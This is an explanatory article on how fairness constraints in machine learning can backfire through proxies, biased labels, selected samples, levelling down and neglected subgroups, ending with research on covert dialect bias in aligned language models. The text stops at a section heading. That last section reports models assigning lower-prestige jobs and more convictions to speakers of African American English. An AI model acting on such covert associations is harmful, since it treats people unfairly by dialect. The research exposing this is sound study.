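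Researchers in one study trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for unequal selection rates between groups such as men and women. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover the protected attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, the classifier tended to become more accurate as the penalty increased. When the task was to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", the classifier's accuracy in identifying sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

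Lohaus and colleagues could also closely approximate the decisions of some of these networks by adding a weighted prediction of the person's sex to an ordinary score. This let them identify people who would have received a positive decision if they had looked like the other sex. So a model can reach parity in its decisions while encoding more information about sex, whereas marginal invariance reaches parity by removing that information.

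How much harm this does within a group depends on the features. If they reveal everyone's sex, as photographs nearly do, a network can in effect apply a separate cut-off to each sex and preserve the ranking within each group. If they only weakly predict sex, as in the admissions data, the model has to reorder people by how typical of their sex they appear.

### When the disadvantage changes sides

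Tightening a parity constraint can also reverse the gap in true positive rates. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the census income data. They withheld sex from the models and used it only to limit the difference between men's and women's average scores. The training also made the models resistant to small, deliberate changes in the inputs.

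Under the strongest attack, moving from the loosest of five limits to the tightest cut the logistic regression's gap in selection rates from 15.4 points to 0.3. But its true positive rate went from 9.8 points higher for men to 19.9 points higher for women. The neural network's true positive rate went from 1.8 points higher for men to 22.5 points higher for women. Someone who monitored only selection rates would have seen steady progress and missed these reversals.

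The relation between the measures explains why this can happen. If p is a group's base rate and every gap is group A's rate minus group B's,

selection gap = p_A × TPR gap + (1 − p_A) × FPR gap + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the lending example with 375 approvals from each group, this is 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × (−0.167) + 0.25 × 0.833 = 0. The last term is positive whenever group A has the higher base rate and the model is better than chance in group B. Parity therefore requires group A to have a lower true positive rate, a lower false positive rate, or both. If group A starts with the higher true positive rate, a tight enough constraint can push it past equality.

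The gap reverses exactly when group B's true positive rate gains more on group A's than the original gap. In the logistic regression without an attack, men's true positive rate was 17.3 points higher than women's before the constraint. A middle setting raised women's rate by 4.5 points and lowered men's by 15.8, so women gained 20.3 points on men and ended 3.0 points ahead. Most of this change came from high-earning men whom the model no longer identified.

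The point where the gap reverses is uncertain. Rivas and Frank ran each setting three times, and near the crossing the results varied between runs by about five points, more than the average gap. The gap changed direction in 18 of 24 individual series. They did not apply the same limits to models trained without attacks, so the size of the reversal may partly depend on training with attacks. A developer who wants equal true positive rates can still use the method to look for the crossing, but has to measure the rates for each new model.

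### If the base rates are unjust

In all these results, an error is a decision that differs from the recorded label. Defenders of demographic parity can reply that the difference in base rates may result from injustice, and that a model that accurately reproduces it is not fair.

One version of this reply is that the records are wrong. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) treats recorded labels as distorted versions of hidden, fair labels that satisfy demographic parity. If 375 people in each of the lender's groups of 1,000 would in fact repay, approving exactly those people would produce no errors, while the classifier that matched the records perfectly would have made at least 250 errors. This argument needs evidence about how the records came to be wrong, since demographic parity gives the right answer only if the true base rates are equal.

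In the other version, the records are accurate but reflect an unjust history. Group B's members may really be less likely to repay because employers and schools excluded their parents. Parity is then a way to share opportunities more equally, even though it causes errors. Whether those errors are acceptable depends partly on the decision. A place on a training course may help someone whom the model rated as unlikely to succeed, while a loan that fails can leave the borrower worse off. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) also offers a theoretical justification for enforcing parity in some learning tasks, though not all.

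A hiring policy adopted because women were excluded in the past can work against its purpose if it reaches parity through proxies for sex. It does so, for example, if it rejects an experienced woman for having short hair and hires a less experienced man for having long hair. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) makes this point about graduate admissions. A model that cannot use sex reaches parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This puts women who apply in machine learning at a disadvantage and discourages others from following them.

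## How biased labels turn a fairness constraint against a group

Equalized odds avoids the errors that demographic parity causes when base rates differ, because it compares people who have the same outcome. In training, though, a developer can only compare people who have the same recorded label. If the recorded labels are wrong more often for one group, a model can satisfy equalized odds on those labels by treating that group worse.

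Suppose police records cover two groups of 1,000 people, each with 200 real offenders. The records are correct for group A, but for group B they list 100 innocent people as offenders in addition to the 200 real ones. The table compares a model that flags only the real offenders with one that matches the records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real offenders | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded offenders | 200 | 300 |
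| Flagging real offenders: recorded true positive rate | 100% | 67% |
| Flagging real offenders: actual false positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Matching the records: recorded true positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| Matching the records: actual false positive rate | 0% | 12.5% |

The model that flags only real offenders makes no mistakes, but according to the records, it misses a third of group B's offenders. A model that matches the records closes this apparent gap and satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it also flags the 100 innocent people recorded as offenders, 12.5% of the 800 innocent people in group B. Flagging fewer of group A's offenders would also equalize the recorded rates, but training for accuracy favours matching the records because that produces no recorded errors.

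A baseline model would also flag those 100 people if it could pick them out. The constraint causes additional harm when the model can't distinguish them from others. Suppose they live in a heavily policed neighbourhood with 150 other innocent people, and the model can't tell the 250 apart. Only 40% of them have a record, so the baseline model flags none of them and makes 100 recorded errors. The constrained model could equalize the recorded true positive rates by flagging only two thirds of group A's offenders, but it would then make 167 recorded errors. Flagging the whole neighbourhood also equalizes the rates, with only 150 errors. The constrained model therefore flags all 250 people, which raises group B's actual false positive rate from 0 to 31%.

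### When error rates differ between groups

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a formula for the hidden gap. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the records,

gap in actual false positive rates = (recorded TPR − recorded FPR) × difference in wrongful recording

where wrongful recording is the share of a group's innocent people whom the records list as offenders. In the table this is (1 − 0) × (0.125 − 0), or 12.5 points. The gap grows as the model fits the records better, and it disappears if the records are equally unreliable for both groups.

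The proof assumes that the model's predictions give no information about who really offended beyond what the records show. This is true of a model that copies the records, but it conflicts with another of the paper's assumptions, that chance decides which innocent people get a record. If chance decides this, the model has no way to identify those people.

Group B is still at a disadvantage if the errors are random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that the recorded true positive rate is then a weighted average of the actual true and false positive rates. In group B the weights are two thirds and one third, because a third of the recorded offenders are innocent. If the model flags 60% of offenders in group A, it can reach the same recorded rate in group B by flagging 80% of actual offenders and 20% of innocent people (0.67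 × 80% + 0.33 × 20% = 60%). Offenders in group B are then more likely to be caught than those in group A, and a model that flags more offenders usually also flags more innocent people.

Errors in one group's labels can also harm the other group. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in census income data and left men's labels unchanged. When they required equal true positive rates, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men. Giving every man the same answer would have been right about 70% of the time. Random errors in both directions pull women's recorded true positive rate towards their false positive rate, so a model that treats both sexes alike can equalize the recorded rates only by becoming worse at telling high earners from low earners.

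Developers who can estimate each group's label error rates can correct both the training objective and the constraint. Correcting both improved accuracy and fairness in the paper's experiments.

### Correct labels from a selected sample

A fairness constraint can fail even if every label is correct, because the labels may cover only some of the people the model will judge. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. A model can satisfy the constraint on that data but not among all applicants. Kallus and Zhou (2018) call the remaining gap "residual unfairness" in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*.

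Suppose loan officers used to approve most creditworthy applicants in group A but only the strongest ones in group B. The creditworthy people on record in group B would then have higher scores than creditworthy people in group B generally. A lender sets cut-offs that approve 80% of the creditworthy people on record in each group. Among all applicants, the same cut-offs might approve 75% of creditworthy people in group A and 60% in group B, a 15-point gap in the true positive rate.

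Kallus and Zhou proved that when past screening gave one group less benefit of the doubt in this way, the constrained model disadvantages the same group again. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, cut-offs that equalized the recorded true positive rates at any level between 58% and 95% gave the disadvantaged group a lower true positive rate among all applicants.

They then used records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy to train a model that predicts whether a person is carrying an illegal weapon. They set the cut-offs so that, among people the police had stopped, the model would target 11% of innocent people in each racial group. For the city's whole population, they estimated that it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. To make these estimates, they reweighted the stops to match the city's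 population by race and police precinct. The exact figures are uncertain because this method relies on a strong assumption that the other recorded details, including the officers' reasons for suspicion, would look the same for people the police never stopped.

A lender that has kept the rejected applications can do better by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, then equalizing the reweighted rates. This works only if the data contain everything that affected both approval and repayment. If officers also relied on impressions from interviews, the lender needs other ways to estimate disparities without the true outcomes.

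### When a constraint undoes the bias

Under different assumptions, a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier from biased data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In terms of hiring, they assume that:

- The best classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong with the same probability, η, for everyone. This makes the groups' base rates equal.
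- Group A's labels are correct.
- In group B, the records wrongly mark a share ν of qualified people as unqualified, and chance decides which ones. They never mark an unqualified person as qualified.
- Some members of group B may be missing from the data. A share β₁ of qualified people and β₀ of unqualified people remain, again at random.
- There is enough data to ignore sampling error.

Suppose 750 applicants belong to group A and 250 to group B, and the data include all of them. Half of each group look qualified. Of those who look qualified, 80% are, and of those who don't, 20% are. Half of the qualified people in group B are wrongly recorded as unqualified. So of the 125 people in group B who look qualified, 100 are qualified but only 50 are recorded as qualified. A baseline model rejects all 125, because rejecting them produces 50 errors against the recorded labels and accepting them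 would produce 75.

Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A. That avoids 25 recorded errors in group B but adds 225 in group A, where 300 of the 375 people who look qualified are. Accepting everyone who looks qualified therefore produces fewer recorded errors. It also satisfies the constraint: because qualified people are mislabeled at random, the rule still accepts 80% of those recorded as qualified in each group.

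With r for group B's share of the population, recovery requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0

The first condition means that rejecting everyone produces more recorded errors than the best classifier, and the second means the same for accepting everyone. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold no matter how many qualified people are recorded as unqualified, as long as some are still recorded as qualified. If the first condition fails, the constrained model rejects everyone in both groups.

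Equalized odds does not work here because the best classifier accepts qualified people whom the records label unqualified, and they are counted as false positives. In the example, its recorded false positive rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B, so the constraint rules it out. Blum and Stangl also considered demographic parity inadequate, but Sharma and Deshpande later derived conditions under which it works.

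Sharma and Deshpande also showed that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They extended the result to cases where some people are harder to classify than others, and to any distribution of data if the model can leave uncertain cases unclassified. But recovery can fail if the same bias repeatedly enters the data. They also caution that such simple models of bias do not faithfully capture historical injustice.

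### Where the two sides differ

These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about whom the recorded positives represent. A constraint on true positive rates is reliable if the people recorded as positive are a representative sample of the real positives in each group. This condition holds in Blum and Stangl's model, where errors only remove people from the recorded positives, at random. It fails in the policing example, where the records include innocent people among group B's positives, and in the lending example, where the creditworthy people on record are stronger applicants than those who are not.

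This suggests that a developer in the policing example could more safely equalize only the recorded false positive rates. Everyone in group B recorded as innocent really is innocent. A model that flags only the real offenders would pass, since it flags nobody recorded as innocent in either group. This is the recovery result with innocence as the favourable label. The constraint would be less reliable if the wrongly recorded people all came from one neighbourhood, because the records would then list too few of its innocent residents as innocent.

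The assumption that the best classifier works equally well for both groups also matters. If the best classifier finds 90% of qualified people in group A and 70% in group B because the features are less informative about group B, equal opportunity rules it out even when the labels are perfect. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by citing crimes for which arrest rates differ widely between groups although offending rates are similar. These examples support that assumption for those crimes, but don't show that chance decides whom the police arrest.

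### Experiments with planted bias

Researchers can test these effects by adding bias to a dataset and keeping the original labels for evaluation. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. The table shows the resulting gaps in true positive rates for six of their eight tests. The last column shows how well the other features predict a person's group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

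| | Original data | Group left out | 20% of positives hidden | All positives hidden | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (sex) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Census income (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays (sex) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions (skin type) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
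| Employment (race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Hiding a group's positive labels often widened the gap a great deal, while leaving the group out entirely usually changed it little. The effect of hiding labels was largest where proxies for group membership were strong, because a model that can recognise a group's members learns to give them fewer positive predictions. If it can't recognise them, the wrong labels lower the true positive rate for both groups and the gap grows less.

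Adding data from a disadvantaged group can therefore widen the gap. When 20% of the group's positive labels were hidden, including the group in the training data widened the gap in six of the eight tests, though most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest case was marital status in the census data, where including unmarried people widened the gap by 0.13. Including them with unaltered labels also widened it by 0.07, so biased labels explain only part of the increase. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from such groups for testing before using it for training.

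Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, tested eight corrections applied before or after training, so none of the models had a fairness constraint in training. They started with student records in which men and women had similar results, treated these as fair, and lowered the scores of one sex before converting them to pass or fail. Evaluating the models on the altered labels gave misleading figures for accuracy and equalized odds. Demographic parity was unaffected because it does not use labels.

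Selectively removing people from the data distorted all the measures. For example, when weaker members of the disadvantaged group were more likely to be missing, demographic parity looked closer than it was. *How to Be Fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) had already shown in theory that minimizing a fairness measure on biased data does not always produce the fairest result.

On the original labels, Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar result for school records that have both biased and unbiased labels. Stronger fairness interventions reduced accuracy on the biased labels but increased it on the unbiased ones. Methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who has only biased labels may choose the wrong method.

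### Changing the target

Sometimes the better remedy is to change what the model predicts. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting patients by a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

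Equalized odds could not have corrected this, because it would have compared patients with the same costs. If a very sick Black patient had received little care, the records would show low costs, and leaving that patient out would count as correct under the constraint. Demographic parity could have raised the number of Black patients selected, but the algorithm would still have ranked them by cost. A patient with two illnesses and regular specialist visits would have ranked above one with five illnesses and little access to a doctor. Predicting need instead of cost changes both how many patients are selected from each group and which ones.

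A new target can also be biased. Diagnoses reflect need better than costs do, but people with poor access to care are also less likely to get a diagnosis. Other records, like the subjective labels in Amsterdam's welfare data, depend on officials' opinions. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to compare several possible targets, using statistical tests and the judgement of people who know how the records were created.

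## Equality gained at the expense of other groups or of everyone

Even with accurate labels and a sensible target, a gap can close because people are made worse off. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients at risk of lung cancer. Among patients who will develop the disease, it flags 80% of white patients and 60% of Black patients. The developers lower the cut-off for Black patients until the second figure rises to 70%. Lowering it further would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept, but they can still close the remaining gap by raising the cut-off for white patients until the first figure falls to 70%.

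The true positive rates are now equal. But for every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, the model misses ten more than before, and this last step helped no Black patient. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use a similar example to criticise levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

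### Why training levels down

A model meets a requirement for equal true positive rates whether the rate in both groups is 90%, 70% or zero. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and that model tends to perform worse for the better-served group than one trained without the requirement.

For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. This gives group A 200 more approvals than group B. In each group, 200 people have chances spread evenly between 40% and 50%, and another 200 between 50% and 60%. The lender could close the gap by lowering group B's cut-off to 40%. Of the 200 people this adds, 90 would repay and 110 would not, so the lender would make 20 more errors. Or it could move group B's cut-off to 45% and group A's to 55%, which would add only ten errors because everyone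 affected has a 45% to 55% chance of repaying. Of these two options, training for accuracy favours the second, although it turns down 100 people in group A. If the lender has enough money for everyone, rejecting them does not help group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, with calibrated scores, the most accurate way to reach parity produces this pattern of gains for one group and losses for the other. They also ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they limited the gap in selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates on census income data. Each time, the worse-served group gained and the better-served group lost. Reweighting with IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same effect on German credit records. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which hides these losses.

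To find out whether the losses were necessary, Mittelstadt and colleagues replaced equality with a minimum. If r is the rate that matters, such as the selection rate or the true positive rate, they require

r_A ≥ m and r_B ≥ m

where m is the lowest acceptable rate. Lowering group A's rate never helps to meet this requirement. On the census data, ordinary demographic parity raised women's selection rate and lowered men's. A suitable minimum raised women's rate by just as much and left men's unchanged, so the men's loss had not been necessary for the women's gain. A higher minimum brought women up to the men's original rate, at a greater cost in accuracy.

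This approach relies on a separate cut-off for each group, which US law forbids for employment tests. Someone also has to choose m, and a large gap can remain above it. A higher selection rate is not always a benefit, since extra cancer flags can lead to unnecessary treatment.

Sometimes an intervention makes both groups worse off. Tan and colleagues tested GapReg, which adds a penalty for group disparities to the training objective, on photographs of skin lesions. They measured how often the model ranked a malignant lesion above a harmless one. This rate fell from 88.8% to 85.6% for the better-served age group and from 84.7% to 82.6% for the other, narrowing the gap from 4.1 points to 3.1. The equalized odds score rose from 87 to 98 out of 100, so a developer who looked only at fairness scores would have seen a large improvement.

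### When a loss can be justified

Some philosophers hold that equality is good in itself. The standard objection is that abolishing public housing would then be better in one respect than giving it only to some groups, even though nobody would benefit. Most egalitarians reply that they value people's welfare as well as equality. If so, anyone who argues for making one group worse off has to point to some good that comes of it.

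When scans are scarce, flagging fewer white patients harms them but can help Black patients. If the hospital can scan only 100 patients a week, every white patient it flags may take a place that a Black patient needs. Whether this trade-off exists depends on the number of scanners, which is not part of the model's training objective. Buying another scanner might also remove the need to choose.

A loss can also be justified where people compete and their relative position matters. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a score that is too high for men and accurate for women. Correcting the men's scores makes men worse off but moves women up the ranking, even though the women's scores stay the same. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of college sport in the United States, where prestigious men's programmes have long received far more money than women's. Most colleges could not afford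 to fund everyone at that level, so equal funding requires some cuts for men. A cancer diagnosis is different, because an accurate result for one patient does not make another patient's result less useful.

Their last justification is political pressure. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The measure was meant to help extend the right to them. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everyone alike when it closed its public swimming pools after an order to desegregate them, but it did so to avoid sharing them with Black residents. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

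Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise make a model worse for the better-served group so that it is harder to sell until it works for everyone. Withholding the model would put the same pressure on the buyer without giving any patient a worse prediction. They conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in machine learning, partly because developers seldom consider what purpose it would serve.

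### Correcting for one attribute at the expense of another

The people who lose may also belong to a group that nobody measured. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman but rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the four groups are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex. The example is deliberately extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

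Correcting for a single attribute can create or worsen such a disparity. In the hiring records below, 60% of men and 40% of women got a job, but white and Black applicants were hired at the same rate, 50%. Kamiran and Calders' formula for reweighting by sex gives hired women and rejected men a weight of 1.25, and hired men and rejected women a weight of 0.83.

| | Hired | Rejected | Hired, weighted | Rejected, weighted |
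|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30 | 10 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Black men | 90 | 70 | 75 | 87.5 |
| White women | 70 | 90 | 87.5 | 75 |
| Black women | 10 | 30 | 12.5 | 25 |

After weighting, men and women both have a hiring rate of 50%, but the rate is 56% for white applicants and 44% for Black applicants. This is because the weights count hired women, who are mostly white, and rejected men, who are mostly Black, more heavily. The original records already favoured white applicants within each sex, but this did not show in the overall rates because most of the men were Black and men were hired more often.

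Changing decisions near a cut-off can have a similar effect. Reject option classification, which adjusts a trained model's outputs, approves uncertain cases from the disadvantaged group and rejects uncertain cases from the advantaged one. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each combination of race and sex, and approves 60 white men, 45 white women, 45 Black men and 30 Black women. Approval rates differ by 15 percentage points both between the sexes and between the races. Many of the uncertain cases will be white women and Black men, who each belong to one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group. If the lender corrects for sex by approving 15 more white women and rejecting 15 more Black men, the gap between the sexes disappears. But the racial gap doubles, with approval rates of 60% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants.

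In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They took five datasets with two protected attributes each, applied 11 methods to one attribute at a time, and measured fairness on the other. With four types of model and three fairness measures, this gave 120 scenarios per method, each run 20 times. The table shows how often fairness on the ignored attribute fell, for six of the methods and on average.

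| Method | Any fall | Large, statistically significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE (adds artificial records to balance groups) | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier (builds a fairness measure into training) | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds correction after training | 22.5% | 3.3% |
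| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% |

Because results vary by chance, a method with no effect on the ignored attribute would still seem to reduce fairness in about half of the scenarios, so the average of 57.5% in the "any fall" column is weak evidence of harm. The large falls are much stronger evidence, and three methods caused them in more than 60% of scenarios.

Reweighting rarely did much damage in these tests, perhaps because the protected attributes were almost unrelated. Their correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.10, compared with −0.6 in the hiring example, where most men were Black and most women were white. Chen and colleagues found that fairness on the ignored attribute fell less often when people advantaged on one attribute also tended to be advantaged on the other. But correlation explains only part of the difference. Two medical survey datasets had almost the same correlation,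 yet fairness fell in 64% to 74% of scenarios in one and in 48% to 52% in the other.

Correcting for both attributes together often works better. Chen and colleagues measured the largest gap between any two combinations of attributes, such as white men and Black women. Reweighting narrowed this gap in 90% of scenarios, and two newer methods, FairMask and MAAT, narrowed it in 93% and 98%. Reject option classification narrowed it in only 7%. Averaged over all the methods, correcting for two attributes reduced accuracy by 2.4%, slightly more than the 2.1% for one. The loss in F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%.

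This becomes harder as the number of attributes grows, since ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations. Developers also cannot demand equality for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a model gets wrong always form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues instead define a large family of subgroups in advance and require, for each one,

share of the population × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

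where γ is the tolerance. In their example, Black women are 25% of the population and their selection rate is 50 points below the overall rate, which gives 0.125. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, the same shortfall gives only 0.005. The formula keeps developers from chasing random variation in tiny groups, but it also gives those groups less protection.

Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to find the worst-treated subgroup in every case, but in practice an ordinary learning algorithm can search for it. Their training method alternates between this search and adjusting the model to treat the subgroup better. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the method approximately equalized false positive rates across many subgroups based on 18 protected attributes, and the models still made useful predictions.

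### Fewer cases but a worse worst case

An intervention can also reduce the number of people treated unequally while making the most extreme case worse. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* by taking one person's record and changing only the protected attributes, such as race, sex and age. They divided the network's scores into 20 bands of five percentage points and counted how many bands the versions of that person fell into. A count of two means the protected attributes made some difference, while a count of 20 means the same person could receive almost any score if only those attributes changed.

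Researchers searched 18 networks trained on census income or bank marketing data for discriminatory cases, then retrained each network on a set of the cases found in it. In one bank marketing network, retraining cut the number of cases from 1,608 to 264, but the worst case worsened from six bands to nine.

Akash and colleagues write that retraining often made the worst case more extreme, but their results show this in only six of the 18 networks. Six others had already reached 20 bands before retraining, so their worst case could not rise. The number of cases fell in 12 networks overall, including three of the six whose worst case became more extreme. These results support checking the worst case after an intervention, but they do not show that retraining usually makes it worse.

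In two thirds of the networks, adding rules to the original network reduced the worst case more than retraining did. The rules blocked predictions for the kinds of people whose scores depended most on protected attributes, such as those with a certain combination of working hours, marital status and type of employer. Anyone whose prediction is blocked still needs a decision, so an organisation that uses such rules has to make it another way.

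### How often interventions help

The broadest comparison of methods is *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested 17 methods, including several versions of the same method. Seven of the 17 adjust a model's outputs after training. The tests covered seven types of model and eight tasks, such as predicting income without bias by sex or reoffending without bias by race. The researchers ran each of the 938 resulting combinations 50 times.

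Fairness improved significantly in 46% of scenarios (24% to 59%, depending on the fairness measure). Predictive performance fell significantly in 53%, and fairness and performance both fell in 25%. The 54% of scenarios without a significant improvement in fairness include some where it declined and others where it did not change significantly. The most successful method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios.

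Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with a deliberately crude form of levelling down, which replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer. As that share grows, the groups become more equal because more people get the same answer, whatever their circumstances. Any serious method should balance fairness and performance better than this. In the 2023 study, which corrected for two attributes at once, the methods did so in only 52% of cases on average, ranging from 9% for the worst method to 81% for the best.

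Both studies used the same few public datasets as much of the field, so their results may not carry over to other data. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection, FairGround, with 44 datasets and 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. They trained 5,440 models to compare seven methods with a baseline model. Many interventions changed fairness or performance by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy, and the ranking of the methods varied across datasets.

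Simson and colleagues then tried to predict how well each method would work from the characteristics of the data. How accurately the other features predicted a person's group mattered for every method, while differences in base rates were important for some and almost irrelevant for others. A developer therefore has to test a method on data like their own rather than rely on its average performance. Even FairGround covers only part of the range of possible data, since nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States.

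Tan and colleagues ran twelve of their methods on up to seven image datasets each, which gave 83 combinations of method and dataset. The table shows how each group's performance on test images compared with the baseline.

| Result compared with the baseline | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Neither group did worse | 22 |
| The worse-served group gained and the better-served group lost | 9 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
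| The better-served group gained and the worse-served group lost | 13 |

Most often, both groups ended up worse off. GapReg had this effect on five of the seven datasets, and it never left both groups at least as well off as before. These counts include small differences that may be due to chance, and one of the datasets contains birds, grouped by their background, rather than people.

A thirteenth method, RandAugment, did better than all of these, although it was not designed to reduce bias. It randomly distorts the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so that the model learns from more varied examples. With RandAugment, neither group did worse than with the baseline on any of the seven datasets. On one skin disease dataset, performance for the worse-served group rose from 88.4% to 90.2%, and the gap between the groups narrowed from 2.9 points to 2.5.

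On five of the datasets, however, RandAugment slightly widened the accuracy gap because the better-served group gained more. In a test of recognising ethnicity from faces, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 66.3% to 67.7%, while the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A developer who judged methods only by the gap would have rejected RandAugment there, even though it improved accuracy for both women and men.

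## Language models trained to avoid open prejudice

Language models can also score better on the measure that developers track and still be biased in other ways. Developers first train a base model to predict text, much of it from the web. They then train it further on human feedback and sample answers, partly to stop it from giving prejudiced answers. This second stage, known as alignment or post-training, works best on questions that openly mention a group. Biased associations with indirect cues, such as a dialect, a name or an ambiguous word, can remain.

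Researchers call open prejudice "explicit" or "overt" bias, and they call prejudice that indirect cues bring out "implicit" or "covert" bias. To measure alignment's effect on either kind, they compare an aligned model with its base model. The comparison is imperfect because alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, and this alone can change its answers on a bias test.

### The same message in two dialects

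In some sociolinguistic experiments, people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this for language models and called it matched-guise probing. The model receives a text in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy", and the same message in standard American English, beginning "I am so happy". A prompt asks what a person who says this tends to be like, and the researchers record the probability of words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". In its simplest form, a word's association with the dialect is the average, over all pairs of texts, of

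log [P(word | African American English text) / P(word | standard text)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the first text and 0.1% after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. The prompt never mentions race, so the difference has to come from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4 from 2023. The adjectives the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than those in any recorded survey of Americans' stereotypes about Black people, going back to 1933. But when the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

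To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the covert stereotypes did not change significantly (−1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5). The gap between overt and covert grew from 1.4 to 2.1 points only because the overt stereotypes became more favourable. The researchers point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

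The covert associations also affected decisions. In invented trials where a short text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

### When "black" could be a colour

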